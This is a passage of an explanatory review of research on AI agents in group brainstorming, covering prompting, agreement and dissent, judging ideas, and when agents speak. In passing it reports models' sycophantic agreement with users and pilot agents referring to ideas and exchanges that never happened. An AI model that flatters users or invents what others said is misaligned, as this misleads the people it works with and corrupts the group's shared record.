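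The experiment can't establish this explanation, though it is plausible, because two people from the same department don't spell out what they both know. The pairs that worked from a transcript had the afternoon session and the others the morning, and far more of the afternoon pairs failed to submit a plan (26 of 97, against 4 of 97). The model that graded the plans also favoured longer ones. The biggest problem is that many afternoon pairs never managed to hold their call, so they had no transcript to work from. The 23 of these with a scored plan averaged 12.3, while the 22 pairs that followed the procedure averaged 12.5. If drafting from a transcript had caused the low scores, the pairs without one should have done better.

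### Separate chats, separate versions

People who use private chats can also lose track of one another's context. In the bicycle study, ten of the 16 pairs that used the model mostly shared one chat, with one person typing and both discussing the answers. The other six mainly used separate chats. In one of these six pairs, both partners asked the model for the entire design with similar prompts, and the two designs began to diverge. Jackson and colleagues call this "context drift". The pair solved it by having one partner type all the prompts.

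Newer and more capable tools don't remove the problem. Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI. The AI Worked*, gave three teams of four researchers 100 minutes to produce a scientific paper using Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot. Most of the work with AI happened in private sessions. One team's summary of its hypothesis, drafted by Claude, used unexplained acronyms that made it hard for the other members to follow. A participant described AI as a "multiplier for personal work, not team work". Observers logged 33 exchanges with AI, and for 27 of them they recorded no decision about what to do with the output. The teams may have decided privately, or the observers may have been too busy to note it.

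Afterwards, the teams wanted to go through the stages together and asked for ways to share their sessions and combine context from different members. No team asked for a stronger model or one that could read more text. The study was a pilot with no comparison teams working without AI, and Sankaran and Banerjee acknowledge that it can't separate the effects of AI from those of the deadline. Four people with 100 minutes to write a paper might well split up the work and lose touch with one another even without AI.

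An agent that participates in a shared channel avoids this problem because everyone can read what it received and how it answered. But everyone also sees every suggestion it makes, as they did with Koala.

### Experience that nobody has written down

The bicycle study gives some idea of how much people contribute that was never in the brief. Jackson and colleagues sorted the 29 creative elements by where they came from:

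| Source of the element | Number |
|---|---|
| A designer's knowledge or experience | 8 |
| Imagining oneself using the app | 2 |
| An ambiguity in the requirements | 2 |
| Thinking about the underlying goal | 2 |
| An analogy with another app | 1 |
| The model developed a designer's idea | 4 |
| The model's answer gave a designer an idea | 1 |
| The model suggested it | 9 |

People alone account for 15, and the largest source of these was their own experience. One designer added a detector for indecent photos because his employer handles many images every day. The campus existed only in the exercise, so the designers had no special knowledge of it. A team working on its own product would presumably have more experience to draw on.

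However, a model is trained on text about many people's experience. It suggested content moderation to one pair and a filter for inappropriate content to another, both close to what that designer took from his job. Three of its nine suggestions were the same idea, keeping track of how full each bicycle park is. Two separate pairs thought of using police records of thefts, which the model did not suggest. Jackson and colleagues describe the model's suggestions as mostly standard features. GPT-3.5 Turbo could therefore supply what most experienced designers know, but less of what only a few would think of.

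A conversation between people can also turn what they vaguely know from experience into a request that a model can answer. One designer mentioned that at work "we're pressed all the time to think about cost". This led the pair to discuss who would pay to run the app, and they decided it should be the city, which would want figures on how people used it. They then asked the model which figures to collect.

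It is less clear that people's unwritten experience gives them an advantage when the problem itself needs rethinking, which designers call problem reframing. If office workers complain that the lifts are slow, a designer might decide to make the wait less boring and improve the lobby instead. In August 2024, Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o helps with reframing (*No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, 2025). They gave each of 280 people with design experience one of three problems, such as an office whose staff have always had lunch together but can no longer agree on a restaurant. Sixty-two worked unaided. The rest either chatted freely with GPT-4o, had it generate new framings directly, or followed a nine-step procedure in which the model first set out why the problem was hard and who had a stake in it.

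Fifteen of the participants with the best understanding of reframing rated the results. None of the three methods produced framings that were reliably more novel or useful than those of people working alone. The nine-step prompting did no better than free conversation. One participant felt the model couldn't grasp "why" the lunchtime culture mattered, including the need to keep lunch casual and spontaneous.

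The experiment doesn't show that this gap in understanding did any harm, since people who used the model did no worse than those who worked alone. The designers and the model had only a short description of an invented problem, so no one had private facts to hold back. The three problems concerned everyday social life, which the designers presumably knew from experience, but this gave those working alone no measurable advantage. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small benefit from the model. Shin and colleagues also report that, among people using the model, those who understood reframing better produced framings about 13% more novel than the others. They found no such difference among people working alone, but only 18 of those were experts, too few to be confident that the model widened the difference.

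If unwritten experience does matter, a prompt could instruct the agent to ask for it. The library's agent might ask what went wrong at the last open day before it suggests anything for the next one, and the planner who has worked on four open days might then tell it about the second floor. The agents in *DocuTeam* can similarly stop and ask when a discussion depends on a preference or constraint that the person hasn't stated. Lee and colleagues didn't test these questions separately from the system's other features, so it isn't clear how much the questions contributed to the better plans.

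## Can prompts get a model to build on, challenge and judge other people's ideas?

Suppose the planner who has run four open days does tell the agent that families won't climb to the second floor. A good colleague would use the remark, perhaps by moving somebody's treasure hunt downstairs, objecting to a puppet show upstairs, or helping the group choose between the remaining ideas. These are all responses to other people's ideas, and a model that produces many suggestions of its own may still be bad at them.

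Instructions can easily change whether a model agrees with people. Making its objections useful is harder, and nobody seems to have found a prompt that makes a model a reliable judge of ideas.

### Building on a board full of ideas

Shaer and colleagues kept the model out of the first round of their brainwriting sessions, so its suggestions couldn't influence the first ideas that people wrote down. In February 2023, 16 students in five teams had 70 minutes to choose a design course project, a physical device or display for people who work or study on the move. Each student silently wrote at least six ideas on the team's online whiteboard, in three-minute bursts. The teams then read all the ideas and asked GPT-3 for more that would add to or build on them. Finally, they picked their favourites and developed them with GPT-3's help.

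Some students made broad requests, such as asking for a list of interfaces that support productivity and don't exist yet. Others started from a particular problem, such as how to keep a portable desk steady on a bus. Once a team liked an idea, it asked the model how people would use it or what features it could have. A broad request contains none of the group's ideas, so the model could build on an idea only if a student typed it in. Four of the 16 students said they had trouble writing prompts that worked.

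The boards held 97 ideas from students, 29 from GPT-3 and 22 that combined the two. To see what GPT-3 had added, the researchers sorted the vocabulary of each side's ideas into clusters of related words. The students' ideas produced 20 clusters and GPT-3's produced 21, with 12 similar between the two sets. Clusters about vehicles, clothing, food and games appeared only in the students' ideas, while those about buttons and dials, screens, and exact measurements appeared only in GPT-3's. GPT-3 seems to have added technical detail more than new areas of life, though this is partly because the prompts asked for features. Half of the students said GPT-3 had widened their view of the problem. Five found it repetitive or uncreative, and one of them complained that "it didn't come up with anything we didn't".

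Yet all five teams chose a project that used an idea from GPT-3. One took its idea of a pillow that detects posture, and the other four combined its ideas with their own. In one of these four, a student had suggested a platform for rating places to work, and GPT-3 had suggested an interactive public display. The team combined the two into a public map where locals pin their favourite spots.

This looks far better than Koala's record of one chosen idea in ten, but the course required students to use GPT-3, and a project counted as combined if any ingredient came from the model. There were also no teams without GPT-3 for comparison. In the map project, GPT-3 supplied part of the idea, but the students saw that the two ideas belonged together.

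### AI colleagues with different roles

A developer can instead write standing instructions that tell the model to build on others' ideas. In the system from *Towards AI as Colleagues*, which runs on GPT-4o, a person chooses several AI colleagues with different professions. Each has a prompt that sets its expertise, its way of talking and how often it takes part. At every turn, GPT-4o is prompted first to rank the colleagues to decide who should speak next, then to write that colleague's response to the conversation so far. In "Explore" mode, the colleagues are prompted to offer a wide range of ideas, and in "Focus" mode, to evaluate, combine and narrow down existing ones. One participant brought in the problem of karaoke in self-driving cars and, with three AI colleagues, settled on a version that responds to the passengers' mood but processes their data locally.

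Twenty people used both this system and a single agent similar to ChatGPT. With the AI colleagues, they rated their results as better and more novel, elaborated more on their ideas, and felt more strongly that they were working with somebody. However, they were rating results they had just produced themselves, and in Hu and colleagues' blind ratings, personas made no difference to creativity. The two systems also differed in several ways besides the roles, including the modes and the facilitator. Each session had only one person, so the experiment can't show how well the AI colleagues would build on the ideas of people who disagree with one another.

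Roles can also represent people who aren't in the room. *Towards AI as Colleagues* describes an earlier system, Weaver, in which a panel of AI advisers takes turns considering an idea's wider social effects. The library's agent could similarly speak as a wheelchair user, or as a neighbour who dislikes noise. This should work for objections common enough to appear in a model's training text, such as a step at the entrance, but it can't reveal what the library's actual neighbours think. Even with a profile and a briefing, Khan and colleagues' stand-in for an absent team member came up with that person's ideas only about half the time. The model would have much less information about a stakeholder whom nobody has interviewed, and the group might wrongly feel that it has consulted them.

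### Telling an agent to agree or disagree

*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of an agent's attitude, run in August and September 2025. The analysis covered 905 people, who each spent ten minutes in a typed chat with two teammates. In some groups, one or both teammates were undisclosed GPT-5 agents. Standing instructions made each agent either supportive (encouraging and seeking consensus) or contrarian (questioning assumptions and proposing alternatives). Both kinds had the same task information and checked the chat about every 25 seconds, posting half the time.

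Each group either ranked 12 items by their value for survival after a plane crash in winter, discussed whom a self-driving car should protect, or made up a film plot about artificial general intelligence. People did the task alone before the chat and again afterwards.

Three other papers appear to describe the same sessions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The latest, *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), is mainly about whether people can tell agents from humans. Participants couldn't, but on seven-point scales they rated contrarian agents as more conflictual than supportive ones (4.25 against 2.51) and trusted them less (4.87 against 5.57).

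The table compares groups of three people with groups of two people and one agent. The film-plot figures come from *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025), and the survival scores come from *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025).

| | Three people | With a supportive agent | With a contrarian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival: people's average error after the chat | 43.2 | 37.3 | 32.5 |
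| Film plot: groups with an idea, then an objection, then a synthesis | 13% | 12% | 38% |
| Film plot: groups with an idea, then agreement, then a synthesis | 20% | 45% | 38% |

On the survival task, people who had worked with a contrarian agent ended up clearly closer to an expert ranking than those in all-human groups. Their total error, which adds up how many places each item is from its expert position, was about ten places lower. The gain with a supportive agent was smaller and could be due to chance.

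Neither attitude measurably increased the creativity of the film plots. Jin and colleagues measured by computer how wide a range of meanings each plot brought together, and Yan and colleagues had two people rate the plots for originality, elaboration and coherence without knowing which condition they came from. Both teams scored the plots that people wrote alone after the chat, so they could have missed a better plot in the chat itself.

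People who had worked with a contrarian agent also felt less safe taking risks in front of the team, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Raters scored these groups' discussions lower than those of all-human groups, and scored discussions with a supportive agent higher. The raters read the whole chat, including the agents' messages, so some of this difference may come from what the agents wrote rather than from any change in the people.

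That finding is hard to reconcile with Jin and colleagues' description of the objections as "productive friction". Their evidence is that an objection was followed by a synthesis in more of the contrarian groups. But the method allows other messages in between, and the agent supplied most of the objections, so a group with many objections will contain this sequence more often even if they have no effect. The message immediately after an objection is better evidence. In all-human groups, people were more likely to follow an objection with a new idea, whereas in groups with a contrarian agent, another objection was more likely to follow.

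### Does prompted dissent bring arguments or only a tone?

One contrarian agent in the survival task wrote, "Nah, the lighter has no fluid. Doesn't work." The message is blunt but contains a fact that a group could use. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*, two raters coded whether each claim in the chat came with a reason. Claims with and without reasons occurred close together more often in groups with contrarian agents than in the other groups.

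People's rankings were better when a larger share of their reasoning correctly applied a principle to the situation, such as how to stay warm in the snow. Giving reasons for a larger share of their claims had no reliable effect, and if anything went with slightly worse rankings.

The agent may already have had the answer from its training. The survival exercise dates from at least 1987, so GPT-5's training data probably included the expert ranking. People had a lot to learn from that ranking, since their average error before the chat was 46.1, close to the average of (12² − 1) / 3, or 47.7, from ranking the 12 items at random. Both kinds of agent would have had this information, but an agent instructed to build consensus is less likely to tell people that they are wrong. On this reading, the contrarian prompt worked by making the agent more likely to share correct information. In the film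 plot task, which has no correct answer, the agent's objections brought no gain.

This matters for ordinary agents because models tend to agree with their users even when not told to, which researchers call sycophancy. The experiment had no agent with neutral instructions, so it can't show which of the two an ordinary agent resembles more. An agent in a group chat also has several people to agree with, and they may want different things.

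Changing the tone might reduce some of the harm. Contrarian agents used fewer positive words than people did, and more negative and moralising ones. In Yan and colleagues' analysis, the lack of positive language accounted for part of the drop in discussion quality, but the wording they measured explained little of the loss of psychological safety. People may dislike a teammate that keeps objecting, however politely. Jin and colleagues recommend limiting how often an agent objects and having it offer options or a summary along with its criticism. They didn't test this, but it fits their finding that objections tended to produce more objections. The library's agent might be told to name one problem with the group's favourite idea and suggest a way round it.

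### Devil's advocates

A devil's advocate argues against whatever the group is about to agree on, whether or not it has a real objection. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, November 2026) reported a trial in which 138 groups of three people had to pick the best of three job candidates. Each person had some facts that the others lacked, and everyone's own facts pointed to a different candidate, so a group had to share its facts to find the right one.

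In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and could send a summary, a nudge to someone who had gone quiet, or an argument for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. All three members picked the right candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of the groups without it. It made no difference whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each person privately.

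GPT-5 had no information about the candidates beyond what people wrote in the chat, so its dissent could only prompt people to share the facts they held, not supply missing ones as it may have done in the survival task. Groups with the shared version mentioned more of the privately held facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7.

The improvement can't be attributed to the devil's advocate alone, because most groups also received summaries. A group counted as correct only if all three people agreed, and groups with GPT-5 were far more likely to be unanimous about a candidate, right or wrong. Some of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-5 helping groups reach agreement. Choosing the candidate with the most top ratings is also quite unlike brainstorming, where nobody has a fact that settles which idea is best.

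A model can also voice an objection that a person is afraid to make. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a junior member who disagrees with the majority can send their argument privately to an agent running on GPT-4o, which rephrases it and presents it to the group as its own. The argument still comes from someone who knows the situation, and the model only hides who made it. This could suit the library planner who has doubts about the second floor but doesn't want to contradict the director.

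Such support may matter even when it doesn't change the decision. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant felt less isolated because an AI devil's advocate had also disagreed with the majority. Another thought that if the outcome would be the same anyway, deciding without the AI would take less energy.

### GPT-4 as a judge of ideas

After the brainwriting sessions, Shaer and colleagues tested whether a model could help groups choose ideas. In June 2023 they had GPT-4 rate all 148 ideas from 1 to 5 on relevance, innovation and insightfulness (how deeply an idea reflects an understanding of the problem). They repeated this 29 times, each in a new context, and averaged the results. Three expert researchers and six design students rated the same ideas blind.

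The unusually careful prompt defined every point on every scale, and the researchers refined the definitions about three times. They first had the experts rate a few ideas and discuss their disagreements. Then they had GPT-4 rate some ideas and explain its scores, and used wording from its explanations in the definitions. The human raters used the resulting definitions too, which may have brought their ratings closer to GPT-4's.

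| Average rating (1–5) | Relevance | Innovation | Insightfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ideas: experts | 3.57 | 2.79 | 3.01 |
| All ideas: students | 3.38 | 3.11 | 3.13 |
| All ideas: GPT-4 | 4.19 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
| Sleep mask: experts | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Sleep mask: students | 3.33 | 3.83 | 3.17 |
| Sleep mask: GPT-4 | 4.57 | 4.93 | 4.33 |

GPT-4's ratings were generous, but generous ratings can still put ideas in the right order. Their correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The students' correlation with the experts was only slightly higher, at 0.60. GPT-4 did quite well by comparison, partly because the experts often disagreed among themselves, which left no clear standard to match.

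GPT-4 was better at spotting weak ideas than at finding the best. It put three of the experts' four lowest-ranked ideas in its bottom six. It ranked one of their top four ideas second and the other three elsewhere in the top half. Shaer and colleagues conclude that teams could safely have discarded the ideas GPT-4 rated low, since no team had chosen such an idea for its project. But five chosen projects are too few to show that this would have been safe.

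The sleep mask in the table was one of those five projects. It changes temperature during a journey and vibrates before the wearer's stop. GPT-4 gave it almost full marks for innovation, but the experts gave it 2 out of 5. The design students agreed with GPT-4, so the experts may have seen similar products before or been too harsh. A team that relied on GPT-4 wouldn't have known that the rating was open to dispute.

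Models newer than GPT-4 are not clearly better judges. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would get 50%, or about nine fewer pairs than the best model. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, two scored close to chance and one scored below it.

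### Why a good source of ideas can be a poor judge

Chen and colleagues' agents, which outperformed experienced safety researchers, could test every idea and see its score, so they didn't need to recognise a good proposal before trying it. In TASTE, the models had only the text of the proposals. A brainstorming group is in the same position, since it has to choose among ideas before any of them has been built.

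Someone who produces many ideas needs only one of them to be good, but a judge has to find that one. Suppose a model has written eight ideas for the open day, and a judge compares them two at a time in a knockout tournament. The best idea has to win three comparisons. If the judge is right 60% of the time, the best idea wins the tournament with a probability of

$$0.60^3 \approx 0.22,$$

compared with 0.125 if the judge picks at random. A judge who is right 77% of the time finds it with a probability of 0.46. (This assumes that every comparison is equally hard. In practice, a very good idea should beat a very bad one more often than that.) Small errors in judgment add up quickly, even when the list contains an excellent idea.

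The same model is also a poor judge of its own suggestions. Whatever made it likely to produce an idea may also make it rate that idea highly. The groups left out most of the ideas Koala backed, and the scoring agent in Luan and colleagues' loop ended up giving every solution full marks. A different model might judge the ideas better, but models learn from similar text, so they are likely to share some preferences.

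Information about the situation matters more for judging ideas than for suggesting them. An agent that hasn't been told about the director's refusal can still produce nine usable ideas and one that breaks the rule. If it then has to pick the best, it may well pick the one that breaks the rule.

People aren't good judges of ideas either, so even a mediocre judge can help a group that would otherwise choose almost at random. Since GPT-4 was most reliable on the lowest-ranked ideas, the library's planners might ask their agent which of 30 ideas to drop, check its reasons against what they know, and choose from the rest themselves.

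## Can a model be told when to speak and how much to say?

In a one-to-one chat every message is for the model, but few messages in a group chat make it clear whether the model should answer. When the library's planners ask their agent which ideas to drop, it clearly should answer. But a planner who writes "What about parking?" may want an answer from a colleague, from the agent or from nobody in particular.

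In 1974 the sociologists Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson set out the rules people follow in deciding who speaks next in a conversation. A speaker may choose the next person, for instance by name. Otherwise anyone may speak, and whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody starts, the original speaker may carry on. Liu and colleagues examined a collection of typed group chats in which 95% of the messages left the next turn open to anyone. They gave GPT-4o the last five messages and asked who would speak next. It was right 70% of the time after a message to a particular person, but only 12% of the time after an open one, which is no better than guessing. Who speaks next seems to depend on what people have in mind, which the transcript doesn't contain.

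The rule that whoever starts first gets the turn also strongly favors a model, because it can write a paragraph while a person is still typing a sentence. One Koala user felt that the group had "lost the race against the machines". *Beyond What to Say* (2026), a paper about agents that play the party game Werewolf, points out that typed chat also has no end of a turn to wait for, because each message is complete as soon as it appears.

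 An agent could post at any moment, so something has to settle which moments it uses. Developers have tried four main rules:

- The agent answers only when somebody names it. This is how the reactive Koala worked. It never interrupts, but it also never raises a problem that nobody thought to ask about.
- The agent posts at intervals, with some probability. The agents in the experiment by Yan and colleagues followed this rule, at a rate that comes to roughly a dozen messages in ten minutes. The program also stopped them from posting more than three messages in a row. This limits how much an agent posts but takes no account of whether the moment is a good one.
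- The model drafts a reply to each message and scores it, and the program posts drafts that score above a threshold. The proactive Koala worked this way.
- The program keeps a store of short candidate thoughts and posts one when its score is high enough. A thought that doesn't fit yet can wait until it does. Liu and colleagues built their agent on this rule.

### Two versions of Koala

For each message, the proactive Koala's model had to draft a reply, score it, write down whom the message was for, and decide whether to submit the reply or pass. To show what the scores meant, its prompt included a sample conversation in which returning a "good morning" scored 10 out of 100 and led to a pass, while suggesting a vote when someone asked how to decide scored 80.

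Houde and colleagues also told Koala not to dominate and, apparently from the first version on, to contribute about as often as everyone else. With one agent and three people, that would be a quarter of the messages. In the proactive sessions, Koala supplied about three-quarters of the ideas, partly because it sometimes posted whole lists. People in all six groups found it distracting, and at least half of the participants found it intrusive. One typed, "koala - leave the rest to us, ok?", and another compared it to "a pedantic student who wouldn't create space for others to participate".

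Houde and colleagues concluded that Koala was poor at judging its own replies. Llama 2 was also unreliable at working out whom a message was for. They therefore added ordinary program code that overrode the model's score. The code forced a reply whenever a message contained Koala's name and blocked one in other cases, such as when the message contained another participant's name.

Nine months after the first study, 14 of the 18 participants came back to try Koala II, which ran on Llama 3 with a revised prompt that asked for more targeted suggestions and constructive criticism. After one brainstorm, the groups got a settings panel. They could make Koala reactive or proactive, set the minimum score for sending a draft (50, 75 or 90), direct its replies to the main channel or a thread, and have it shorten messages over 1,000 characters.

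Participants found Koala II quieter, better timed and more relevant. No group switched it to reactive mode, although most participants had preferred the reactive version the first time. Participants noticed the improvement before they had used the control panel, so the controls can't explain it. But the model and the prompt had both changed, and participants were comparing Koala II with their memory of the earlier version from nine months before, so the study can't show how much the new prompt contributed.

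Participants rated the controls 4.46 out of 5 for usefulness, but the controls didn't always work as people expected. One person assumed that a "high" threshold meant more messages, when it meant fewer. Three groups moved Koala's replies into threads to reduce distraction, but found that checking the threads drew their attention away from one another. Only one person changed a setting on their own initiative, and later worried that doing so had been intrusive.

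The participants also asked for controls that the panel didn't have. Some wanted Koala to wait until people had started the discussion, hold back while someone was typing, match the group's pace, or ask permission before contributing. Others wanted to adjust its tone or how conventional its ideas were. They differed on who should control the settings, suggesting anyone in a small group, an administrator in a large channel, or the whole group by vote. Some found it natural to tell Koala in the chat to be quieter, but others pointed out that everyone would have to read those messages.

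### Inner Thoughts

Liu and colleagues began by asking 24 people to review their own group chats and explain why they had spoken or kept quiet. Participants most often cited whether a thought was relevant to them and the discussion (77 mentions). They cited filling a gap in what the group knew and leaving room for others 33 times each.

The resulting system, Inner Thoughts, works in five steps. After a trigger, the program retrieves stored facts and thoughts. The model then forms new thoughts of under 15 words and evaluates them, and the program decides whether the agent takes part.

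In the evaluation step, the model first gives reasons for and against posting the thought, because Liu and colleagues found that this made its ratings less generous. It then rates the thought from 1 to 5. Instead of taking a single rating, the program weights each possible rating $s$ by the probability $p(s)$ that the model gives it:

$$\text{score} = \left(\sum_{s=1}^{5} p(s)\, s\right) \times 1.02^{k}$$

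Here $k$ is the number of steps since the agent last posted, so the agent becomes more likely to speak the longer it stays silent. Suppose the model gives a thought a 60% chance of being rated 3 and a 40% chance of being rated 4, so that its score starts at 3.4. If the ratings stay the same, the score passes a threshold of 3.59 after three steps of silence and a threshold of 4.09 after ten. When someone has addressed a message to another person, the agent posts only if the score passes a separate threshold for interruptions.

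To test the system, Liu and colleagues generated 100 casual conversations with four AI participants each. In half of them, the participants used Inner Thoughts. In the other half, a version of GPT-3.5 predicted who would speak next, and that participant replied according to a fixed persona. Ten people watched five pairs of conversations each and preferred the Inner Thoughts version 82% of the time.

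The raters judged simulated conversations in which no people took part, so the 82% isn't evidence that people in a group would welcome the agent's timing. The two systems also differed in both what their participants talked about and when they spoke. Several raters praised the way participants built on one another's remarks, which depends on content as well as timing. Liu and colleagues chose simulations partly because people in their pilot studies had trouble noticing the timing of an agent's messages and paid more attention to style and content.

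Liu and colleagues also ran a smaller study in which 12 people, in pairs, chatted on Slack with three versions of the agent. Six people preferred the moderately active version, four preferred the one that talked constantly, and two preferred the one that spoke only when it had a high-scoring thought. Seven rated that last version worst. The chats lasted ten minutes and were about hobbies, travel and weekends, so a talkative agent had less to interrupt than it would in a three-minute brainstorm. The researchers had set the thresholds by trial and error, and they report that the agent still missed some good moments to speak and interrupted too abruptly at other times.

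### Why models speak too early

The agents in both of these studies ran on models from 2024 or earlier, but newer models still have trouble with timing. For *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 89 people held 35 typed group conversations about research topics or plans for trips and events. Afterwards, the participants wrote factual messages that could have helped, such as the price of a bus fare, and marked the best place for each message in the conversation and the range of acceptable places.

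Fifteen models had to place the same messages. In the realistic version of the test, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time and had to decide at each turn whether to post the message. It couldn't reverse a decision to post.

| Who placed the message | At a participant's ideal point | Within a participant's acceptable range | Too early for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, deciding live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 46.4% |
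| Outsiders, deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 39.7% |
| Models, with the whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% | not given here |

When the models could see the whole transcript, they placed almost no messages early, so they could recognise a good moment once they knew what came next. The live results are averages, and the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, hit an ideal point 32.8% of the time, more often than the outsiders did. The participants themselves all agreed on the ideal point for only 30% of the messages.

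Part of the problem is that only the first yes counts. Suppose a model has just a 5% chance of wrongly saying yes at each turn. After 20 turns that come too soon, it will already have posted with a probability of

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

The outsiders faced the same difficulty, which helps explain why they were often early too. But the models also seem to have judged whether a message was relevant instead of when to post it. Their written reasoning justified posting by the message's relevance at that point in 92.8% of cases, and weighed up whether to wait in only 0.14%. A prompt that asks the model to compare this moment with a later one might help, but Wang and colleagues didn't try different prompts. Letting the models see five turns ahead raised their success rate only from 19.0% to 22.4%, so a short delay probably wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

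Developers can also train a model to keep quiet. A model has to output something each time the program calls it, so *DiscussLLM* (2025) taught models to produce a special marker that means silence. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea with over 215,000 training examples. Its models were much better than untrained ones at deciding when to speak, but they became too quiet and missed about half of the moments when they should have spoken. A second round of training, which penalised missed moments more heavily, cut this to about a fifth. However, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training conversations, so the models learned GPT-4 Turbo's judgements about when an agent should speak.

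Models that haven't been trained to decide when to speak can do so too often or too rarely. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) compared models with human facilitators of online discussions and found that some models opted to step in constantly, while most stepped in too rarely in several kinds of discussion. Small programs trained only to decide when to step in were more consistent.

### Slowing agents down

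Even an agent that speaks at a reasonable moment can write too fast for people to follow. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) put 45 students into groups of three to discuss the ethics of a contact lens that records what its wearer sees. Three GPT-4o agents with different ethical outlooks joined each typed discussion, and a fourth ran it.

The fourth agent handled most of the turn-taking. In the main discussion phases, it gave everyone 15 seconds to press a button if they wanted to speak, then called on those who had pressed it in random order. Each of the other agents volunteered half the time. In pilot sessions, Seo and colleagues had tried rates from 20% to 80%, and people found all of them acceptable. This suggests that how often an agent speaks matters less when everyone is sure of getting a turn. But some students found the fixed turns restrictive, because nobody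 could break in to pursue an interesting point.

Pilot participants were uncomfortable when the agents suddenly posted a lot of text, so the researchers added delays before and after each message. They first based these on typical reading and typing speeds, 150 and 60 words a minute. People found the typing delay too long, at 30 seconds for a 30-word message, so the researchers raised the typing speed to 150 words a minute, which cuts that delay to 12 seconds. They also limited each message to 150 characters and split it into short speech bubbles. Even so, one student in the main study said the agents spoke too quickly to follow.

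In the pilots, the agents also sometimes referred to ideas nobody had proposed or exchanges that had never happened. In a fast discussion, people may not remember well enough to object, and the invented remark then becomes part of the context for everyone's next message. Seo and colleagues responded by setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model's output more predictable but not necessarily more accurate. In a brainstorm, it would also make the output somewhat less varied.

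For summaries, which had the same fault, they changed the procedure instead. When the model summarised a whole discussion at once, it left out some ideas and made up others. The program now has it go through the contributions one at a time and add each to the list only if it is not already there. A similar check could help any agent that claims to build on a colleague's suggestion. The program could require the agent to quote the message it means, and hold back the post if no such message exists.

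### What workplace products do

Many commercial assistants avoid the timing problem by waiting for a request, as Copilot does in Teams and, according to *ChatMuse*, AI Companion does in Zoom. Where agents do take part in a shared chat, their makers have mostly tried to make them less disruptive.

Microsoft's *Building Agents for Teams* (2026) advises developers to have agents use something less intrusive than a new message where possible. An agent can react to a request with an eyes emoji when it starts work and replace it with a tick when it finishes. It can also answer in a thread, or quote an old message so that people know what a late reply refers to. Threads suit Microsoft's example, a code review that most of the channel can ignore, but they got in the way in Koala II's brainstorms, where everyone needed to follow the same discussion.

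People can also use emoji to signal to agents. Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge* describes a channel at Slack where reacting to a message with an emoji adds it to a task list, and an agent picks it up. The rest of the channel doesn't have to read a written instruction.

OpenAI went further and let ChatGPT decide from the conversation when to respond and when to stay quiet, though people could name it whenever they wanted an answer (*Introducing group chats in ChatGPT*, 2025). Groups could also write their own instructions for each chat. In practice, ChatGPT seems to have kept quiet most of the time. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT enters the group chat globally*, a reviewer found that it relied heavily on people tagging it and wouldn't join an argument about dinner uninvited. OpenAI stopped people from creating or joining group chats on July 9, 2026. *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*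 says the company wanted a simpler product and doesn't mention any problem with the model's timing.

### What belongs in the prompt and what belongs in the program

Instructions are most useful for things the model can control within a single message. Koala's prompt asked for replies about as long as other people's, with one suggestion at a time and no repeats of earlier ideas. A current model should be able to follow all of this, though none of these studies tested such an instruction separately. A prompt can also let the model stay silent, as Koala's did with its "pass" option. The model may still misjudge when to pass, so the program needs other limits as well.

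The program has to handle waiting, because a model does nothing between calls. An instruction to give people 20 seconds to answer first has no effect unless the program measures the 20 seconds. The program can also count messages exactly, whereas Koala was told to match how often other people sent messages and didn't. A score from the model is of little use until a developer has chosen a threshold and tested it with real groups. A button is a more reliable way to silence the agent partway through a session than a request in the chat.

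The program running the library's agent could have it reply at once when somebody names it. Otherwise the program could hold each draft until nobody has typed for 15 seconds, then ask the model whether the draft is still worth posting now or would fit better later. It could also stop the agent from posting more than a quarter of the recent messages. The planners would probably need to adjust these numbers, since a group that has run out of ideas may want the agent to speak up much sooner than one arguing about the second floor.

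## Do groups produce better ideas with a model taking part?

An agent can speak at the right moments and still not improve a group's ideas. Whether it would help the library's planners depends on the alternative, which could be the same three people without the agent, a fourth colleague in its place, or people who work separately and pool their ideas. It also depends on whether we judge the whole list, only the ideas people thought of, or the one the group picks.

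Controlled experiments published by December 2026 have found mixed results. Adding a model's ideas tends to make a group's list of ideas more original on average, but people's own ideas rarely improve. A model seems to be no better than another person as a partner in idea generation, and it leads to less varied ideas. Most of these experiments used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and they were designed to compare groups, not prompts.

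### Groups with and without an agent

*An Extra Brain In The Room* (Specker, Bucher and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for brainstorming in large groups, designed to resemble a human participant as closely as possible. In an experiment with 42 people, the agent widened the range of topics and made the ideas more novel. Large groups may gain more from an agent than small ones, but 42 people can form only a few large groups, so one unusually lively group could have affected the result. If the agent's own ideas were counted, both improvements could also have occurred without any change in what people contributed.

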